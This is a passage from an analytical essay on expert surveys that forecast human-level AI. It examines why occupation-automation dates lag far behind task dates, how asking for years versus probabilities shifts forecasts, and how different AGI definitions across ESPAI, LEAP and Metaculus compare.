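Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over a worker's easier tasks, she can spend more time on the rest and do them better. Her pay may rise, because her part now determines the value of everything else. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices, which add up how exposed each task is to AI, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs.

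The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI as taking over unbroken chains of steps. The data fit this model, since the steps AI carries out tend to be adjacent, and AI does fewer of the suitable steps in jobs where those steps are scattered. A language model supplied the order of steps within each job, so Demirer and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten alternative prompts to check whether the results depended on the prompt. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how economists measure exposure, concludes that scoring tasks as independent will misidentify which jobs are at risk.

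These models show how far "almost every task" can be from "every job", but they don't make it consistent to put HLMI decades before full automation of labor. They describe a world in which machines can do some tasks and not others. If a machine outperforms a human at every step, it also outperforms her when performance on the steps is multiplied together.

Suppose there are 702 occupations with 20 tasks each, or 14,040 tasks, and machines can do 95% of them. That leaves 702 tasks. If these are spread evenly, each occupation has one left, so no occupation is fully automatable. If the number of remaining tasks then halves every seven years, it takes about 66 years to get down to the last one. Someone who takes "every task" to mean roughly 95% of tasks, and "all occupations" to mean literally all, could therefore put the two dates 66 years apart without contradiction. This is the strongest form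 of the second explanation because it also covers AI researchers, whose job would be automated after HLMI if one of its tasks is in the last 5%.

The halving time of seven years was chosen to produce the right answer. With a halving time of three years, the wait would be 28 years. And progress on the last few tasks might well speed up once machines can do nearly all research.

### How long a delay respondents expect

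Another part of the survey comes close to asking for the delay directly. Respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the probability that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years and within 30 years of that point. Grace and colleagues report median answers of 10% and 60% in the 2023 survey. This is a higher bar than full automation of labor, which only requires machines to be better and cheaper, so the answers should, if anything, overstate how long respondents think it takes to get from all tasks to all jobs.

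The task forecast can be combined with the estimates of how soon after HLMI machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions. Suppose HLMI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of 24 years, and the delay that follows has a constant yearly chance of ending, with a 60% chance that it ends within 30 years. The chance that machines are vastly better at all professions then reaches 10% after about 18 years and 50% after about 57 years, in 2080. The actual occupation forecast reaches 10% after 14 years and 50% after 93 years.

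The delay that respondents themselves gave is long enough to explain the early end of the occupation forecast and around half of the gap at the median, but it leaves some 36 years unexplained. The calculation treats medians as if they described one person, and the question may have made the delay look short by mentioning HLMI just beforehand. But most respondents gave better than even odds of passing a higher bar within three decades, which they should not have done if they really believed that whole jobs lag seven decades behind tasks.

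The difference between doing tasks and doing a whole job is the best-supported explanation. It fits the forecasts for AI researchers and the last-job answers, and it shifts the early end of the curve as well as the median. But it doesn't seem large enough to explain the whole gap. A minority of respondents who were thinking of adoption could explain much of the rest, since people who answer "never" affect the median far more than the 10% point. The effect of listing hard jobs first could also explain much of it. The missing assumption about science and the idea of physical work look minor.

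If this explanation is right, 2047 is closer to a forecast for machines that can do nearly any well-defined task they are given than for machines that can do literally everything.

### An experiment that would separate the candidates

ESPAI's two blocks of questions differ in several ways, so a better experiment would vary each difference separately. Researchers would give each respondent either the task or the occupation question, and toss a separate coin to decide whether to make each of the following changes.

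| Change | Expected result if this difference matters |
|---|---|
| Include the assumption about science in both questions, or in neither | The gap shrinks when the two questions match |
| Ask first for four examples and the last one to fall, or ask for no examples | Both dates are later with examples, and the gap shrinks when neither group has them |
| Say that physical work counts | The task date moves later |
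| Explain at length why adoption doesn't matter | The occupation date moves earlier |
| Say that doing an entire job counts as a task | The task date moves later |

Five changes and two questions make 64 versions, but each comparison can use the whole sample. To see whether one change narrows the gap, the analysts need only four groups: the task question and the occupation question, each with and without the change. If 1,580 people took part, as in the 2024 round, each group would have about 395 people, nearly twice as many as answered the occupation question in 2022.

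At the end, every respondent should see both definitions side by side and have a chance to revise her dates. If she says that the two events are the same and changes one of her dates, that supports the first explanation; if she keeps both dates and explains the difference, that supports the second.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The LEAP author wrote in the same exchange that the panel is testing how much framing affects its results and will share the findings later. The author also asked for suggestions.

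Some of this work could use existing answers. After both questions, respondents to the 2022 questionnaire could comment on how they had interpreted them and which considerations had mattered. Someone could count how many people in the occupation group mentioned laws, unions or customers who prefer a human. They could also check whether people who named a manual job as the last to be automated gave later dates for all occupations than people who named mathematicians. If they did, physical work would deserve more weight than it gets here.

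## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The task and occupation questions differ in several ways at once, so nobody can be certain which differences change the forecast dates. ESPAI also contains a comparison in which only the question format differs. The organizers randomly assigned half of the respondents to the fixed-years format and half to the fixed-probabilities format. For the task question, both halves read the same definition of HLMI, the same instruction about feasibility and the same assumption about science, so any difference in their dates beyond chance is due to the format.

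In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts took twice as long to reach 50% when people were asked for probabilities instead of years. The forecast from the 875 people who named years for given probabilities reached 50% in 2040, after 17 years, while the forecast from the 837 who gave probabilities for given years reached it in 2057, after 34 years. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups.

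### The same direction in every round

The 2022 round gave the same pattern, as Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

| Round | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37 years |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 24 years |

The two formats gave forecasts 17 years apart in both rounds, and the predicted wait became 12 years shorter in both formats between 2022 and 2023. So the format strongly affects the forecast but hardly affects the change between rounds. This makes the survey more useful for tracking how opinion is moving than for getting a date.

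Part of the evidence for 2016 is a regression in Grace and colleagues' report on that round. They related the logarithm of each person's median wait for HLMI to the question format, controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34, which means waits about 29% shorter, since e^(−0.34) is about 0.71. The p-value of .044 would be weak evidence on its own, but the team saw effects of the format in all its forecasting questions and in its pilot studies.

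Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, adds that the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for most tasks and occupations. The team had seen mostly the same pattern when it tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, so the effect doesn't seem specific to AI researchers.

### The raw answers

Experts can be asked for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, or for its probability by a given year. Both answers are points on the same curve, so an expert who expects a 50% chance within 20 years must, to be consistent, give at least 50% when asked about year 20.

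The groups can be compared at year 20 without fitting any curves. In 2023, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Half of that group thus reached 50% by year 20. If the format made no difference, the other group's median probability for year 20 would have been about 50%, but it was 30%.

For the other dates in the fixed-years format, we can estimate the implied probability by drawing straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians. Year 40 is two thirds of the way from year 20 (50%) to year 50 (90%), so its implied probability is about 77%.

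| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | Median answer in the fixed-years format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

The doubling also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting can't have caused it. The fixed-years medians reach 10% at year 10 and 50% at year 40, while the fixed-probabilities medians reach those levels at years 5 and 20.

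The averages show the same pattern. Adamczewski reports mean fixed-years answers of 35% for year 20 and 55% for year 40. A straight line between them crosses 50% after about 35 years, and the fitted curves give 34 years.

The comparison is less complete for occupations. The fixed-probabilities medians were 40, 70 and 100 years, and the fixed-years medians were 0%, 2% and 10% for years 10, 20 and 50. The two sets don't visibly conflict at years 10 and 20, where the fixed-probabilities answers imply only that the chance is below 10%. At year 50, a straight line between the 40-year and 70-year answers gives 23%, more than twice the fixed-years median of 10%. The difference in years is modest, however, because the fixed-years median reaches 10% at year 50 and the fixed-probabilities median at year 40.

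In 2016, both sets of answers about occupations happened to cover the same date, so they can be compared without interpolation. According to Grace, the median respondent asked for a year put a 10% chance of full automation of labor 50 years away. The median respondent asked for a probability gave a 3% chance at 50 years.

Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson suggests that the format matters even for a familiar job that most respondents expected machines to be able to do fairly soon. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier. If the formats were interchangeable, about 85% of the fixed-years group would have given a probability of at least 50% by 2043, but their median answer was 50%. Their median for 2073 was 90%, whereas more than 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 90% point before then.

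### Why the answers might differ

The ESPAI reports document the effect but don't explain it. There are several candidates, and the raw answers count against some of them.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it too little. The fixed-years format supplies such numbers. A researcher with no firm view might treat the dates on offer as the range the organizers consider reasonable, and spread her probabilities over it. This would explain the retail salesperson forecasts well, because a last date 50 years away would lead researchers to give later dates for a fairly near event.

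But anchoring on the offered dates can't be the whole explanation, because it should make forecasts of very distant events earlier. The fixed-probabilities group gave full automation of labor a 50% chance within 70 years, while the fixed-years format offered dates of 10, 20 and 50 years. Anchoring on those dates should have made the fixed-years group's forecasts earlier than the other group's, but they were later.

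People may stay too close to the present situation in both formats but start from different points. Someone asked for a year may start from today and move forward too little, which gives an early date. Someone asked for a probability may start from 0%, because machines can't yet do the work, and move up too little, which gives a late date. This is a guess, but it predicts the right direction for salespeople, tasks and occupations alike.

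In the laboratory study *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) found that when people assign probabilities to preset intervals, the intervals anchor their answers. Asking participants for several guesses at the quantity instead was faster, seemed less difficult to them and predicted their later behavior better. It also gave more accurate results when participants had received different pieces of information.

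By mistake, ESPAI's last fixed date was 40 years away for tasks and 50 for occupations. If respondents gave the last date the same probability however far away it was, the mistake would have made the task forecast in this format up to a fifth too early, with a wait of 34 years instead of as much as 42. The true effect of the format would then be larger than a factor of two.

Reluctance to state extreme probabilities is another possible explanation, but it fits the answers poorly. If people avoid numbers such as 97%, their probabilities for distant dates will be too low and the fitted forecast too late. But they should also avoid numbers such as 2%, which would make their probabilities for early dates too high. Instead, the fixed-years answers for HLMI are lower than the other group's at all three dates, including the earliest. Respondents also weren't especially reluctant to give extreme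 answers. More than a quarter gave a 100% chance that a machine could do the retail salesperson's job by 2073, and at least 15% of the occupation group gave a 0% chance of full automation within 50 years.

The fixed-probabilities format makes it harder to give such an absolute answer. Respondents are asked when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which suggests that it will eventually reach all three. They could write "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000 years, so at most 0.5% of that group can have written "never" there. Some skeptics may have named a date only because they were asked for one. This could affect the far end of the occupation forecast, but it can hardly explain why the median wait for HLMI doubles.

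Rounding seems too small an effect to explain the difference between the two groups. Nearly all the medians are round numbers, but rounding to the nearest ten changes an answer by at most five percentage points or five years, and the groups' probabilities for HLMI at year 20 differ by 20 points. In the occupation answers, where the numbers are small, rounding might have turned 2% or 3% into 0%.

Some people may have misunderstood the fixed-years format. The probabilities in this format are cumulative, so the number for 20 years includes the chance that the event happens in the first 10. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 participants in 2023 because their probabilities went down over time, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities. They discarded more answers from 67 participants whose three probabilities added up to 100% and who had also given descending probabilities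 elsewhere. A total of 100% suggests that a person was dividing the chance between periods.

A respondent might answer 20%, 30% and 50% for years 10, 20 and 40 and mean the numbers as shares of 100%, one for each period. She would then be giving HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by year 20, but the analysts would read her answer as a 50% chance by year 40, twice as far away. Her answer would stay in the data as long as she never gave descending probabilities. This misreading can't be a general explanation of the difference, since the typical answers for occupations and for the retail salesperson don't look like shares. The anonymized answers are public, so someone could remove every set that adds up to 100% and see how much of the difference remains.

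The format that asks for a year can also be misread. When asked when there is an "even chance", some respondents may have given the year they considered most likely. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. With a gamma distribution of shape 2, for example, a median 34 years away puts the most likely year about 20 years away. But the two formats' 10% answers also differ by a factor of two, and this misreading wouldn't change those answers.

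### Experiments that compared the two methods

The disagreement between the two formats matters more because neither is known to be more accurate. Grace and colleagues wrote in their report on the 2016 round that they averaged over the two because there was no clear guidance on which was more accurate. Earlier surveys of AI timelines had asked for years, while psychologists who study forecasting had tended to ask for probabilities. Experiments outside AI have still produced conflicting results.

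*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) favors the equivalent of the fixed-years format. In one method, participants saw a fixed probability, shown as a marked sector on a wheel, and gave the value of a quantity that matched it. In the other, the experimenters fixed the value and participants gave the probability. Fixing the value had a small but consistent advantage. Participants more often gave answers in a consistent order, and their estimates were more accurate and precise. It was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. On this evidence, the later date of 2057 would deserve somewhat more trust.

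Murphy and Winkler (1974) found the opposite with weather forecasters in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*. They worked with four forecasters in Denver who had an average of 26 years of experience. Two gave ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. The other two gave probabilities for ranges 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit wide, centered on their best estimate. The temperature fell within the ranges whose width the forecasters chose about as often as they had said it would, but the probabilities for the fixed-width ranges were on average considerably too high.

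Only two people used each method, so the difference could come from the forecasters themselves. The weather result also doesn't carry over neatly to AI. "The next 20 years" is a range of fixed width, so the weather result would lead us to expect AI researchers to give it too high a probability. But the researchers who assigned probabilities to such periods gave lower numbers than the other group's answers imply. If they shared the weather forecasters' bias, even these numbers would be too high, and 2057 would be too early. However, the weather forecasters were judging ranges around their own best estimate, while an AI researcher may think the most likely date is well outside the next 20 years.

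*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger study, in which 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the dollar-ruble exchange rate on a given day. Each participant got some questions in both formats. In the fixed-probabilities version, people named the values that the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the other version, they divided 100% probability among five ranges, such as 80 to 85 rubles.

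People's accuracy was much more stable across surveys in the fixed-probabilities format. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was .58 in that format and .26 when people divided up probabilities. Accuracy in the middle three surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth surveys with fixed probabilities, and 17% in the other format. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed probabilities especially for finding good forecasters.

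That advantage is in reliability. The researchers scored the formats by different rules, so the result doesn't show that fixed probabilities bring the average forecast closer to the truth. If everyone named dates ten years too early, the fixed-probability format could still separate the better forecasters from the worse ones. Like Abbas and colleagues, the researchers also found that some people who had to name values for fixed probabilities put them in an impossible order.

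A University of Maryland dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, comes closer to the AI case because its questions were about when events would happen. For individual forecasters, fixed cut points gave more accurate forecasts than random ones. This is mildly reassuring about offering everyone the same dates, even if they act as anchors, but it doesn't settle whether to offer dates at all.

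The evidence for either format is weak, and none of these experiments tested forecasts decades ahead. The researchers who gave dates for HLMI have had no practice like that of the Denver forecasters, who learned the next day whether they had been right and had done so thousands of times before.

### What this means for the gap between tasks and occupations

The organizers randomized the format within both groups, so the format cannot have caused the 69-year gap. The gap also appears in the raw medians for each format.

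Changing the format moved the forecast date for the same event by 17 years, even though the change carries no information about AI. The forecast wait for full automation of labor was 3.9 times the wait for HLMI, which is about the ratio the format effect would produce if it were applied twice. This makes it easier to believe that wording alone could shift expert forecasts by decades and produce a gap of that size, though nothing in ESPAI shows that the format effect can be repeated in this way.

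The two effects may have different causes. A researcher could have a stable impression of how fast AI is moving but translate it into numbers badly, giving one forecast when asked for a year and another when asked for a probability. Hearing about surgeons and AI researchers could change the impression itself, or lead her to think the organizers mean something more demanding. The format experiment is strong evidence for the first cause but provides little evidence about the second. It supports the view that experts have no settled date in mind, but they may also have taken "task" and "occupation" to mean different things.

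Nobody in ESPAI answered the same question in both formats, so the survey can't show how people would choose between conflicting answers. The organizers could tell a respondent who says a 50% chance is 20 years away that others with her view, asked for a probability, gave 30% for the same date, and ask which answer she prefers. If most people chose the answer from the same format, that would be some reason to prefer it, at least as a record of what researchers believe after reconsidering.

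Until then, comparisons between surveys have to use answers given in the same format. Earlier surveys had asked respondents to name a year, and put a 50% chance of something like HLMI between 2035 and 2050. In 2017, Grace therefore compared them with the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format, 2057, rather than the combined forecast of 2061. The new survey still gave a later date, but it had also used a more demanding definition.

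## Do forecasts follow the definition of human-level AI?

Changing the answer format moves the forecast dates even though the event stays the same. Since 2012, survey teams have also varied the event, setting the bar for human-level AI at most professions, 90% of tasks, 99% of tasks, every task or every desk job. A machine that can do 99% of all tasks can also do 90% of them, so people who answer the question as written should give the stricter milestone a later date. People who see several definitions do give later dates for stricter ones, but the definition makes surprisingly little difference when each group sees only one.

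### When the same people see several definitions

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey completed by 164 people who were approached at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Each person forecast when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of all paid human tasks at least as well as a typical human. The median times to a 50% chance of reaching each level were 10, 25 and 50 years.

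The number of people whose forecast amounted to "never" also rose with the share of tasks, from five for 50% of tasks to six for 90% and 15 for 99%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any wait of more than 5,000 years as "never". When the survey asked about a single, broadly capable system instead of many specialized ones, the median wait for 90% of tasks rose from 25 years to 32.5, but the median for 99% stayed at 50.

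These medians lend some support to the second explanation of the gap between tasks and occupations. The share of tasks that machines can't do falls from 50% to 10% in 15 years, and from 10% to 1% in another 25. It therefore halves about every six and a half years at first and every seven and a half years later, close to the seven years needed in the earlier example with 14,040 tasks. In that example, 1% is about 140 tasks. If the number remaining kept halving every seven and a half years, machines would be able to do the last one around 2120, between ESPAI's occupation dates from 2016 and 2023. The number of tasks is invented, so the match is partly luck, but a researcher with the typical views of 2018 could have arrived at a date like 2116 just by taking "all" literally.

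ESPAI respondents don't seem to have taken "every task" to mean literally every task. Among the 2016 respondents asked to name a year, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2057. In the 2018 forecasts, which also asked for years, that date corresponds to about 97% of tasks.

However, the 2018 respondents saw the percentages in ascending order, page by page, which encouraged them to give different answers. Someone who has just written 25 years for 90% of tasks is unlikely to write 25 again for 99%. The result shows that researchers can tell the definitions apart when the survey makes the difference obvious, but not that they would do so unprompted.

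In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe an older and much smaller example. Twenty-one participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as people, gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test (holding a conversation like a human) by 2040, and do Nobel-level research by 2045. The order is sensible, but the dates for the third-grade exam and Nobel-level research are only 15 years apart.

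### When each group sees only one

Most surveys use a single definition, so testing how a stricter definition affects forecasts means comparing different groups in different years. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The survey called this "high-level machine intelligence", a name ESPAI later used for a much stricter milestone. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040.

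This definition is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most working people have. A machine that could drive, sell, clean and do office work might meet the second standard long before the first. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was.

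Grace explains that the ESPAI team tightened the definition in 2016 partly because it feared that earlier respondents had pictured a fairly low level of performance. In the same answer format, the median forecast then moved from 2040 to 2057. We would expect a later date if researchers followed the definition.

But in a survey from the following year, the looser milestone got a later date than the strict one had. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh used the looser definition again to survey about 300 authors and fellows in AI and robotics. The median dates for the two expert groups were 2061 and 2065. Walsh's respondents also judged which of a list of occupations were at risk of automation. If they did this first, it may have made their dates later in the same way as ESPAI's list of jobs.

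The early date of 2040 may be due more to who answered than to the definition. Walsh points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference, whose attendees work directly on general intelligence, while only 29 were among the 100 most cited AI authors. The AGI group's median was 2040, compared with 2048, 2050 and 2050 for the other three groups.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) adds a survey from late 2019 that used two definitions. The table lists these surveys roughly from the loosest definition to the strictest. All of the results predate ChatGPT, so they don't show what researchers expect now.

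| What machines must be able to do | Respondents | Survey date | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks, at a typical human's level | Attendees of three AI conferences | 2018 | 2028 |
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | 170 people in four groups | 2012–13 | 2040 |
| The same | AI and robotics experts | 2017 | 2061 and 2065 |
| 90% of paid tasks, at a typical human's level | Attendees of three AI conferences | 2018 | 2043 |
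| More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 289 researchers | 2019 | 2060 |
| 99% of paid tasks, at a typical human's level | Attendees of three AI conferences | 2018 | 2068 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 259 researchers (ESPAI) | 2016 | 2061 |
| The same | 49 of the 2016 respondents | 2019 | 2076 |

The 2018 rows all come from the same people. Without them, the table shows only a weak relationship between the strictness of the definition and the forecast date. Three samples of experts gave dates between 2060 and 2065 for most professions, for more than 90% of tasks and for every task.

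### The two groups of 2019

The 2019 survey is easy to misread because its two groups saw different definitions. Zhang and colleagues gave the easier milestone, more than 90% of tasks, to researchers who were new to the survey. They gave ESPAI's original definition to 49 people who had answered that question in 2016.

The new group's forecast for the easier milestone reached 50% in 2060, two years later than the full 2016 sample's date of 2058 for the stricter one. (The published date is 2061, but Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the old answers with their own averaging method to make the two forecasts comparable.) Measured from the time of each survey, the wait was 42 years for every task and 41 years for almost every task. Zhang and colleagues take the similar waits as a sign that beliefs were stable, but if beliefs had been stable and people had followed the definitions, the second wait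 should have been clearly shorter.

The recontacted group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076 while the definition stayed the same, so the shift must come from changed opinions, chance or both. Chance is a real possibility because the group had only 49 people, and the change was not statistically significant.

Perhaps expectations hardly changed between 2016 and 2019, the 14-year shift is noise, and the new group paid little attention to the "more than 90%". Or perhaps researchers had become more pessimistic, but the easier definition offset this in the new group's forecasts.

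If the second reading is right, we can estimate the size of the definition's effect. In 2019, the recontacted group's date was 16 years later than the new group's. But their date had already been four years later than the full sample's in 2016, perhaps because few of those who replied again had studied in Asia, where researchers tend to expect earlier dates. Subtracting those four years leaves about 12 for the definition. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the same 49 people. The questions also differed in small ways. Zhang and colleagues describe only the recontacted group's question as assuming that science continues undisturbed. They could have tested the definition's effect directly by giving half of the new group the old definition.

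The forecasts for specific milestones make the first reading somewhat more plausible. Respondents in 2016 forecast when a milestone would be feasible, while those in 2019 forecast when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which is harder. Yet the dates for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier. The forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, for example, went from 2059 to 2034. If researchers based their forecasts for human-level AI on their milestone forecasts, those should have moved earlier too. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the new respondents' milestone forecasts and their forecasts for human-level AI.

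The answer format had a clearer effect than the definition. In the new group, naming years for fixed probabilities was associated with waits about 43% shorter, based on a coefficient of −0.57 in a regression on the logarithm of the wait. (The paper's text gives 57%, apparently by reading the coefficient as a percentage.) This result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, but it agrees with the ESPAI experiments.

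If "more than 90%" and "every" produce nearly the same date when different people see them, the word "occupation" alone probably doesn't explain the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in ESPAI, where each group also saw only one definition. The list of jobs that came before the occupation question is a more likely explanation, because it made respondents think through concrete cases, much as the rising percentages did in 2018. The word could still matter if "occupation" brings a different picture to mind while respondents overlook a percentage in the middle of a long definition.

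### Same definition, different people

Isolating the effect of who answers requires keeping the definition and the survey date fixed, and Walsh's survey comes closest to doing this. In it, experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI answered the same question. The readers' median date was 2039, 22 to 26 years earlier than the experts' dates.

Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. One of the three conferences in the 2018 survey was devoted to human-level AI. After controlling for job, region and gender, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that its attendees predicted waits about half as long as attendees of the two general machine-learning and AI conferences did, for both 90% and 99% of tasks. Raising the share of tasks from 90% to 99% doubled the median wait, a difference about as large as the one between conferences.

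The American public expected human-level AI much sooner still. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a 50% chance by 2026. The milestone was AI that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. The 2019 definition, for which researchers gave 2060, sounds similar but sets a much higher standard, because it compares AI with the median human who does the task for a living. For surgery, that person is a surgeon, whereas the median human can't perform surgery at all.

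GovAI argues that definitions don't explain why the public's dates are so early, because the difference is too large and a 2017 pilot survey found similar results with what the chapter calls the ESPAI definition. But the definition it quotes from the pilot is about computers that operate with the intelligence of an average human being, which is far easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The pilot therefore can't rule out an effect of the definition. The argument about the size of the difference is stronger, since Walsh found a gap of more than 20 years between the public and experts with identical wording.

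### Definitions in use in 2026

The latest large expert forecast of AGI comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job.
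- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

Forecasters predicted whether and when more than half of the LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

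People will probably quote the 2050 without its condition. With an 80% chance overall, the unconditional probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That point is halfway between the conditional median and the 75% mark, so the experts' unconditional date is about 2057. (This treats the medians as one person's forecast.)

A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. "The vast majority" is vaguer than 90% of the tasks in every occupation, and the footnote mentions neither the cost limit nor the panel's agreement. Readers who use the footnote's definition will attach the date to a different event, and the Forecasting Research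 Institute doesn't explain the difference in the post.

LEAP's definition is easier to meet than ESPAI's task question in some ways, because it leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job and allows a higher price. It is harder in other ways, because it requires a commercial product, a high percentile and a majority vote. Even with its condition, the LEAP date is still later than ESPAI's December 2024 forecast of 2042. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and the surveys were 16 months apart. No available comparison separates the effects of these differences.

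Metaculus defines general AI with concrete tests. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question on a prediction market, the question requires a single unified system. One test is a two-hour conversation, with images and audio files, in which judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. In July 2026, the median date on Metaculus was November 2030 for general AI and September 2027 for an easier milestone called "weakly general AI".

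Metaculus forecasters thus expected the harder milestone three years later than the easier one, but when a forecast is made can matter just as much. In February 2025, the median for general AI was April 2030, according to a stored copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A year later it was April 2033, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and it then returned to 2030. New forecasters had joined in the meantime, so even when the question stays the same, changes of opinion can't be fully separated from changes in who is forecasting.

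The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

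| Milestone | Respondents | Survey date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | 2047 |
| The same | AI researchers (ESPAI) | December 2024 | 2042 |
| 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
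| General AI, by a set of tests | Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | 2030 |
| Weakly general AI, by easier tests | Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | 2027 |
| A wide range of intellectual tasks | 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |

These dates span more than 20 years, and here the definition probably explains a good part of the spread. Passing a set of tests, or doing "a wide range" of tasks, requires less than outperforming strong professionals in every desk job. Superforecasters and Metaculus users both have practice in forecasting, yet their dates are about 17 years apart. But nobody has published a comparison in which the same people answered both questions.

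The Cybernews survey does show the same people responding to a stricter definition. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence, defined as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of fields, exists. But "a wide range" is as open to interpretation as "most professions" was in 2012. A researcher who says that AGI exists and one who expects it in ten years may agree about what current systems can do.

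### A date without a definition

ESPAI's indirect median estimate was 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This estimate does not require choosing between the two definitions, because it extrapolates from the pace of progress in respondents' own areas. Grace and colleagues divided the years each person had worked in an area by the share of the distance to human level covered in that time. If an area has covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance takes 20 years at that pace.

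The formula, as given in the journal report, measures time from when the respondent started working in the area, so in the example only 15 years would remain. If the published 19 years is also a total, the remaining wait is about five years shorter for someone with the median time in the area. Acceleration would shorten it further. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

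Turning these projections into a date for all of AI is harder. Some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and others are abilities, such as speech recognition. One very successful method could automate everything while the other areas stay far from human level, or every listed area could reach human level while tasks outside those areas remain to be automated. Grace and colleagues therefore claim only that it would be surprising if most researchers expected their own area to reach human level very much earlier or later than AI as a whole.

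The occupation date fits poorly with what researchers reported about their own areas. If someone has worked in an area for five years and another 93 remain at a constant pace, the area must have covered only about 5% of the distance in those five years. If 24 years remain, it covered about 17%. The later date could still be right if progress slows near the end, or if the last jobs need abilities outside every current research area.

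The closeness of 19 and 24 years may also explain why definitions matter so little when people see only one. A researcher could answer the task question by thinking about how fast her field has moved and how far it still seems from human ability. She would need only a vague idea of human level, and she would give the same number for "every task" as for "more than 90% of tasks". If people answer this way, those who report faster progress in their own area should also give earlier dates for all tasks, and the link should be weaker for people who first had to think about surgeons and salespeople. Researchers could check this in ESPAI's published answers, at least for respondents who got both sets of questions.

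## Units, examples and answer options that steer the reply

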